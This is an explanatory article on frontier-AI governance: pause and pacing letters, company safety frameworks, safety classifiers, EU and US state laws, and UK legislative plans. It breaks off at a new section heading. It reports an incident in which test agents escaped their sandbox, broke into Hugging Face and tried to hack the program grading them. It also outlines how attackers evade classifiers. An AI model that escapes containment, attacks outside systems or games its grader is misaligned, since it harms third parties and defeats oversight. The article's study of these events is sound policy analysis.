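# Guardrails, Broad Consultation and Slow Rollout for Powerful AI Systems

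## What the calls ask for and who makes them

Since 2023, researchers, company employees, legislators and campaigners have called for rules limiting what the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them may do, a say in those rules for people outside the companies, and slower development or release. The calls concern a small number of developers, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Early appeals came mostly from outside these companies. By the autumn of 2026, several of their chief executives were making similar requests, and the US government was giving mixed signals about whether it would act on them.

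### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a long first training run, thousands of processors adjust the model's parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), until it predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains it further on example answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. This further training shapes how the model responds to instructions and which requests it refuses. It also prepares the model to work as an agent, a program that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

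Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often starts before any public release. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the use of AI models to build more capable ones, which in its full form involves no humans.

Developers usually release a model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on their own servers. They can then watch for misuse, add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. They can also decline to release a model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and chain them into attacks without a human expert at each step. The company published a technical assessment but kept the model from the public, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026).

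Releasing a model's weights removes most of these options. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, so the developer can't recall it or enforce a filter. Any check has to come before release. Supporters value open weights because they let outsiders inspect and adapt a model without depending on its developer. In the summer of 2026, defenders of open models published a letter that Anthropic did not sign. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about that summer's letters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by warning of cyber and biological attacks, but also said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

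### Guardrails, consultation and slow rollout

A guardrail is a limit on what an AI system may do or on what its developer may do with it. Engineers can build one into the system, a company can adopt one as policy, and a legislature can write one into law. Consultation means asking people outside the deciding body for their views before it decides. That body still makes the decision, so some campaigners also want a share in making the rules. Slow rollout means that a developer deliberately delays or limits a model's training, internal use or release.

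Guardrails, broad consultation and slow rollout can each exist without the others. A government could bind developers by law without consulting the public, and a company could hold a model back for a month on its own judgement. In practice they overlap, since a rule that a model must pass a test before release also delays any model that fails.

A ban forbids an activity outright, though it may come with conditions for lifting it. An indefinite pause stops work with no date for resuming. Slow rollout lets the work continue, but later or in smaller steps. "Pacing", the word that many in the industry adopted in 2026, means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A ban is hard to distinguish from an indefinite pause when nobody knows how to measure the condition for lifting it, because it could last just as long, even if its supporters intend it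 as temporary.

### Four calls in their own words

Two of the best-known calls come from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) targeted systems beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) concerns AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026; the full text is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

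| Date and call | Signers | Request | Who gets a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute letter | 27,565 people by 5 May 2023, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk | "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4"; failing that, a government moratorium | Independent experts, who would help write and audit safety protocols; policymakers |
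| October 2025, Future of Life Institute statement | More than 70,000 people, including scientists, religious leaders and politicians of left and right | "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold | Scientists, through "broad scientific consensus"; the public, through "strong public buy-in" |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, text from thezvi | More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" | No named group; extra time would serve "industry, government, and society at large" |
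| September 2026, Amodei essay | Dario Amodei alone | Slower growth in capabilities, through outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and global coordination | Evaluators, companies and governments; "society must have a say" |

The 2023 letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests, and no leading developer paused. The request was for at least six months, but it covered only training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the signers wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They asked for the pause to be verifiable but did not say how to measure whether a new system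 was more powerful than GPT-4. They did not trust "unelected tech leaders" to decide, but their plan gives tasks to experts and officials and none to the general public.

The 2025 statement has no start date, duration or enforcement plan, and this brevity helped it attract an unusual coalition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signers. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015.

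According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the signers had not explained how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both have a point. The statement is incomplete as a policy because someone would have to decide when a consensus was broad enough or public support strong enough, and it names no body to do this. It still works as a record of who opposes a rush to superintelligence.

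Ball later joined OpenAI, and in July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because he thought it negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he did not know whether one would ever be necessary. Unlike those who made the earlier calls, the signers ask for the means to slow down and leave open whether anyone should use them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described this as a request for tools in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". A commentary in the Deseret News (2026) wrongly said that the signers wanted companies to slow development until humans could be sure of controlling the models.

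The argument for preparing in advance rests on competition. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may keep going even if all would prefer a slower pace. Coordination could change that only if each party can check that the others comply, and the signers say the necessary technical and governance tools do not yet exist. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, in a comment quoted on thezvi, would start with more public information about training and internal deployment in the United States, then build the capacity for agreements that countries can verify.

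The signers did not agree on much beyond this. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would rather have the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Other signers went well beyond the text. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes gave as a reason that researchers can check whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

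Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the signers had understated the danger with phrases such as "emerging risks". Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has an unofficial copy of the list of signers, with 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask, whose tally appears on thezvi, estimated that the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because he took the headcounts from LinkedIn. The shares are small, but senior people are heavily represented. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research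 officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Hardly anyone from xAI appears to have signed.

### The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay

Earlier in July, OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws. By OpenAI's account, which The Decoder summarises, the agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Amodei stresses that a large group of agents worked together, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He accepts that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The attack still changed minds, because a developer's own test had led to a break-in at an outside company,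 with no human attacker and no release of the stronger model. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have called a forced slowdown premature before the attack, but afterwards thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt work and fix its models.

Amodei gave the attack and the speed of progress since the summer as his two reasons to slow down. He attributed that speed mainly to AI's growing role in building new AI. He argued that the agents in the attack did little damage because their abilities were limited, that their conduct was not reassuring, and that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over much of the internet's computing equipment. That timeline is a personal forecast, and the rest of his argument requires only that capabilities may improve faster than developers can correct such conduct.

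Amodei saw little sense in slowing down in 2023. He argues that models could not yet act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had no useful way to spend the time. Current models give researchers real failures to study, and he believes an extra year or two before capabilities become critical could greatly reduce the danger. People who signed the 2023 call for a pause could answer that rules and institutions also take time to build, and that the pause was meant partly for that work.

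His plan has three parts. First, companies would host embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, giving these outside assessors nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. None of these steps, as he lists them, gives ordinary citizens a role, but he also argues for more time, part of which would go to "necessary public deliberations".

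The other chief executives mostly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added a day later that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He also reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work; he had already proposed an industry-wide standards body to test frontier models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent evaluators but insisted that a handful of entities must not control the technology.

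Opponents questioned the companies' motives. The investor David Sacks asked why firms that feared superintelligence did not simply agree not to build it, and compared their demand for regulation to blackmail. Competition is a partial answer, since a laboratory that stops alone does not stop the others. But a single company can make at least short delays, as OpenAI had done that summer when it paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks without waiting for anyone.

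Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had a different complaint. He said dominant Silicon Valley companies were asking to bend competition rules and set standards for everybody, which he called "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose own company the agents had attacked, said that a few laboratories could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. These objections are more about who should write the terms than whether to slow down. Even if the danger is real, that would not make the companies' preferred terms fair. In Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused American organisations of "fearmongering", White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China gave no sign of planning to slow down.

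### President Trump and "joint guardrails"

Two days after the essay, President Donald Trump rejected new limits on AI, posting that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reports that this was his third such rejection in three days. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) also reports his claim that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres.

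Yet Trump had used the word "guardrails" approvingly in May. Flying home from Beijing, he told reporters that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", and when they asked which ones, he referred to "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". In *Инструмент не для всех*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of the trip, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent describes a planned protocol on good practice that would keep powerful models away from non-state groups. That is a much smaller aim than slowing development. Ten days after Trump's September post, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had held a dialogue on AI.

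The same pattern returned in November. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". The NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) presents this as new, though the idea dates back at least to the May remarks. Neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them had emerged.

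The statements are compatible if Trump objects to domestic regulation and multilateral bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. Such a deal would leave little room for consultation and may also be hard to reach. Chris McGuire, who led work on AI policy toward China at the National Security Council under President Biden, told reporters in May that in earlier talks the Chinese side had shown little interest in shared risks and cared most about catching up.

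### What opinion polls can show

Campaigners often cite public support, and the 2025 statement makes it a condition for lifting the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute released a poll of US adults alongside that statement. According to the Center for AI Safety, roughly two in three believe that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that 64% agreed and 5% favoured the status quo.

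A gap of that size is good evidence that few Americans wanted development to carry on unchanged, but weaker evidence that they supported any particular law. The sponsor was campaigning for the position that won, and people can support waiting until a technology is safe while disagreeing about how safe it must be. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up by agreeing. The result doesn't show how many would still agree if waiting meant slower medical research or a Chinese lead, or how many would put the issue ahead of others when they vote. The poll was also taken nine months before the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't reflect any reaction to that.

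Voters in both parties showed their opposition to the unchecked growth of data centres in the midterm elections of November 2026, according to KJZZ. Unlike survey answers, that opposition had consequences for candidates. But residents object to data centres partly over noise and environmental damage, so someone who wants to keep one out of town may have no opinion on how long OpenAI should test a model before releasing it.

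## Guardrails: safeguards in the model, company rules and law

The risk that an AI system will help with a cyberattack shows how guardrails in the model, in company policy and in law work, and where each fails.

### Stopping help with a cyberattack

An attacker might ask a model to find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's network and write a program that exploits it. Technical work on AI safety has typically aimed at systems that are reliable, secure and behave as instructed, as Rough explains in *AI safety* (2026), a briefing for British MPs. A model that only followed instructions would help the attacker, so developers train their models to refuse some requests. Users keep finding wordings that get round this training, so many developers add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones.

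The developer trains the classifier on examples of both. When a user sends a message, the classifier scores how likely it is to be part of an attack. If the score is above a cut-off, the system blocks the request or alerts a human reviewer. Another classifier can read the answer as the main model writes it and cut it short.

Choosing a classifier's cut-off is difficult because attackers are rare. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones out of every million. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would come from an attacker. A higher cut-off would block fewer legitimate users but let more attackers through. A hospital's security team may also need to ask exactly what an attacker asks, so some developers give wider access to customers whose identity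 and purpose they have checked.

An attacker can still divide the job into steps that look innocent on their own or, if the model is open-weight, run the model without the classifier. A filter on users' requests would also have done little against the Hugging Face attack, because no user had asked for it. Agents need other safeguards, such as narrow permissions, monitoring of their actions and a sealed test environment, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack got out of theirs.

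Company rules determine how strong these safeguards must be and what staff must do if the safeguards fall short. The rules often pair a risk threshold with a required action. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" for cybersecurity if it could, for example, automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities.

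The weakness of company rules is that each company judges its own models. Developers told British MPs this year that they would not release unsafe models. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the MPs also heard that companies use different thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

A law can take some of that judgement away from the company. It can require the developer to assess whether its model could help an attacker and to record the evidence. It can also require an outside audit of the assessment and the safeguards. It can make the developer report incidents to an authority, so that others may learn of an attack method before it works again. Finally, it can let the authority forbid a release or order a model offline.

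The US government used a power of this last kind in June 2026, though nobody had written it with AI safety in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that the government put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available. The episode shows that a government can stop a release quickly, but other developers can learn little from it about what would lead officials to do so again.

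### A rule that its author can rewrite

It is hard to say whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts as a guardrail. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it pledged to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic may now continue if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, even where the old policy would have required it to stop.

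The main reason Anthropic gave was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It also argued that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. In place of the pledge, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

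The argument is coherent, but competition was already well known in 2023. A pledge to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because stopping alone had come to seem too great a sacrifice for too little benefit. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge learned that they could not count on it.

Company rules still guard against haste and error inside the company. An engineer who wants to skip a test to meet a deadline cannot rewrite the policy, and a manager who overrides it may have to explain why. The rules offer only weak protection against a considered decision by the company's leaders, who can change them. Legislatures can change laws too, but a developer can't repeal a statute when it becomes inconvenient.

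Company leaders can also slow development when no rule requires it. In November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei presents this and the company's other recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. People outside Anthropic therefore cannot count on another delay.

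California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, offers a partial remedy. It lets a large developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to publish and follow it. The developer can still change the framework, though it must publicly explain any material change within 30 days.

Anthropic responded by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, takes this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". The reason may instead be ordinary legal caution, since lawyers often advise clients to promise a regulator no more than a statute demands. Either way, the legal duty applies to the compliance framework, so Anthropic could probably loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

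### What binds developers at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties of the laws discussed here. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations carries systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies and civil society, gives these developers one way to show that they comply.

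The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The duties mainly concern models on the market, so they are poorly suited to dangers that appear while a company is still testing a model in-house.

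SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Besides following their published frameworks, they must publish a report on each new frontier model and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

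SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, though it may cover an agent that does so alone if the harm is great enough. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one of a few listed ways. Expert help to a human user is on the list only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

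New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the three state laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would provide evidence for better-targeted laws later. He argues that the risks have now arrived and that transparency is no longer enough.

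California officials have reached a similar conclusion. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations prepared with help from four outside experts. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independent organisations, under licences the state could revoke, would test models throughout training and use. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

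California cannot currently order an immediate shutdown, and the recommendations would give it that power. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu news agency, sets out the conditions. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Such an order could work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not on copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

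None of this is binding yet, because the legislature would have to pass it, and members could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Some of the groundwork is already law. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes two recently signed acts that Newsom has told agencies to fast-track. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

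### The White House Accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

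Each company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models' capabilities and conduct, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. In one respect this goes further than SB 53, which does not require an outside auditor. However, the Accord has no penalty, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets no common auditor or testing method.

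Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when the company being audited picks and pays its auditor.

Since October the signatories have set deadlines for the commitments. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Outsiders will be able to see whether an auditor has started work, but will find it harder to judge the standards, which the companies write themselves.

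The Accord may still acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter advises in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. A person suing over a cyberattack might then argue that the developer fell short of its own industry's practice.

### Two plans for binding rules

Two detailed plans for going further appeared in November. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of British MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on the 18th. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on the 30th, with what he calls an "early outline" of American legislation.

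The MPs start by pointing out that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, is widely respected but has no legal powers. It depends on companies' cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, or that anything will be done if it and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The ten gaps it identifies are a useful checklist for Amodei's five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

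| Gap named by the committee | Committee's remedy | Amodei's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide, answerable to Parliament, on evidence from AISI | A qualified agency sets capability thresholds |
| No legal power of access to models | Developers of high-risk systems give evaluators meaningful access | Embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's |
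| No independent verification of safety claims | The regulator can require it | A government agency or licensed third parties test and audit models |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | Assessment when training or internal use starts; a waiting period before a new model helps build the next |
| No required safety evidence before release | An assessment under independent scrutiny | Mandatory risk assessment and testing |
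| No mandatory incident reporting | Reports of incidents and near misses | Reports of serious incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt | The regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend | Authorities can block release, training or internal use |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases | No separate principle |
| Poor liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain; routes to redress | Existing liability stays; obeying the rules is no defence |
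| Poor protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels | No separate principle |

Both plans apply before a model is released, let outsiders check a company's claims, and give an authority the power to hold a model back. In the hospital example, either plan would require someone other than the developer to test whether the model could help the attacker, and would let an authority hold the model back if it could.

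The committee and Amodei differ over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee wants elected ministers to set the limit, AISI to advise and the regulator to enforce it. Amodei wants a technical agency to set capability thresholds, which he prefers to a cap on computing power. He would block the training or release of any model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. This makes his fifth principle hard to assess, because they could be loose enough to change nothing or strict enough to halt the industry.

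The plans also cover different companies. The committee focuses on high-risk systems, which someone would have to designate, and wants criminal penalties for misuse and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep such a model off the British market but would struggle to pause a training run in the United States. An American law could do so directly, but it would not have the same power over a Chinese developer.

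Amodei's position has changed considerably in a short time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo independent tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a release. By the end of November he was also asking for powers over training and internal use. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious reason for the change, since an unreleased model took part in it.

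He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", which makes the plan too weak for some critics. Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They disagree about whether anyone can make such systems safe. Testing and a power to stop may be enough if careful work can make them safe, but otherwise a regulator who approves models one at a time will eventually approve an unsafe one.

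Neither plan is law. After the committee had reported, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails of his own. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists them: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check their work; and the public should have reason to be confident that AI does good. The second and third could fairly easily become legal duties. The others are aims, and a government would still have to decide what a company must do to meet them. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. The MPs had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards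 at home.

### Objections to binding rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks that rules for frontier developers suit companies with many lawyers. He argues that the incumbents would write the rules and keep new competitors out, according to the summary in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation draws accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator.

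His plan exempts smaller companies, and SB 53 already spares them its heaviest duties. This protects the many firms that build products on other developers' models, but it does less for a company trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full requirements just as it began to compete. Compliance costs are probably small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so the greater danger is that an incumbent could help write a standard around its own methods that a rival with a different approach could not meet. The Commons committee's answer is that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them.

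In February 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Regulators can also make mistakes without industry influence. Amodei concedes the point, often associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that officials rarely have the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

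The state of the American testing body lends that complaint some support. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the kind of agency Amodei has in mind for setting thresholds. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could bias the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

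Legislators can limit the harm that a bad regulator does. Amodei's earlier plan allowed the government to block a model only over four named risks and called for protection against political favouritism. California's proposal adds court review. These limits look more valuable given current federal practice. The federal government took two models off the market in June, and by August it had a voluntary framework for testing new models but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called the secrecy "baffling". A statute would at least require officials to give reasons that a company could challenge on appeal.

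Even an honest and competent regulator may end up with little more than reports. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company could not game. He asks who would decide whether a report was good enough, and he has the same worry about tests and audits. He finds that the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain things that are alarming or embarrassing for the company, which suggests that the reports are more than a formality. But these companies wrote them more or less in good faith, and a law must also work on companies that don't.

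One remedy is to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The experts advising Newsom suggest that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and that auditors should send the state their unredacted findings. The Commons committee would also require a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, so that companies could not rely on an outdated report when new dangers arose. A duty to prevent harm has the further advantage that a company cannot meet it by filing a form.

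Some opponents of regulation would rely on the courts instead. Under existing liability law, a company that carelessly causes harm must pay for it, and no official has to predict the danger or choose a threshold. The approach now faces a test in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

Compensation arrives after the damage, however, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. The victim may also have trouble proving what went wrong when the developer holds the records. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), British law gives developers far too much freedom to use contracts to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even when those businesses are poorly placed to find or prevent a fault.

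Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and he would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had obeyed the regulations. A rule written in 2027 won't foresee every attack of 2029, and a developer that knows of a danger the rule has missed should have a reason to deal with it, even if companies may object that they could follow every rule and still lose in court. Regulation also makes lawsuits easier to decide, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with mandatory tests and incident reports when judging whether it took reasonable care against a cyberattack.

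## Broad consultation: who takes part and on what grounds

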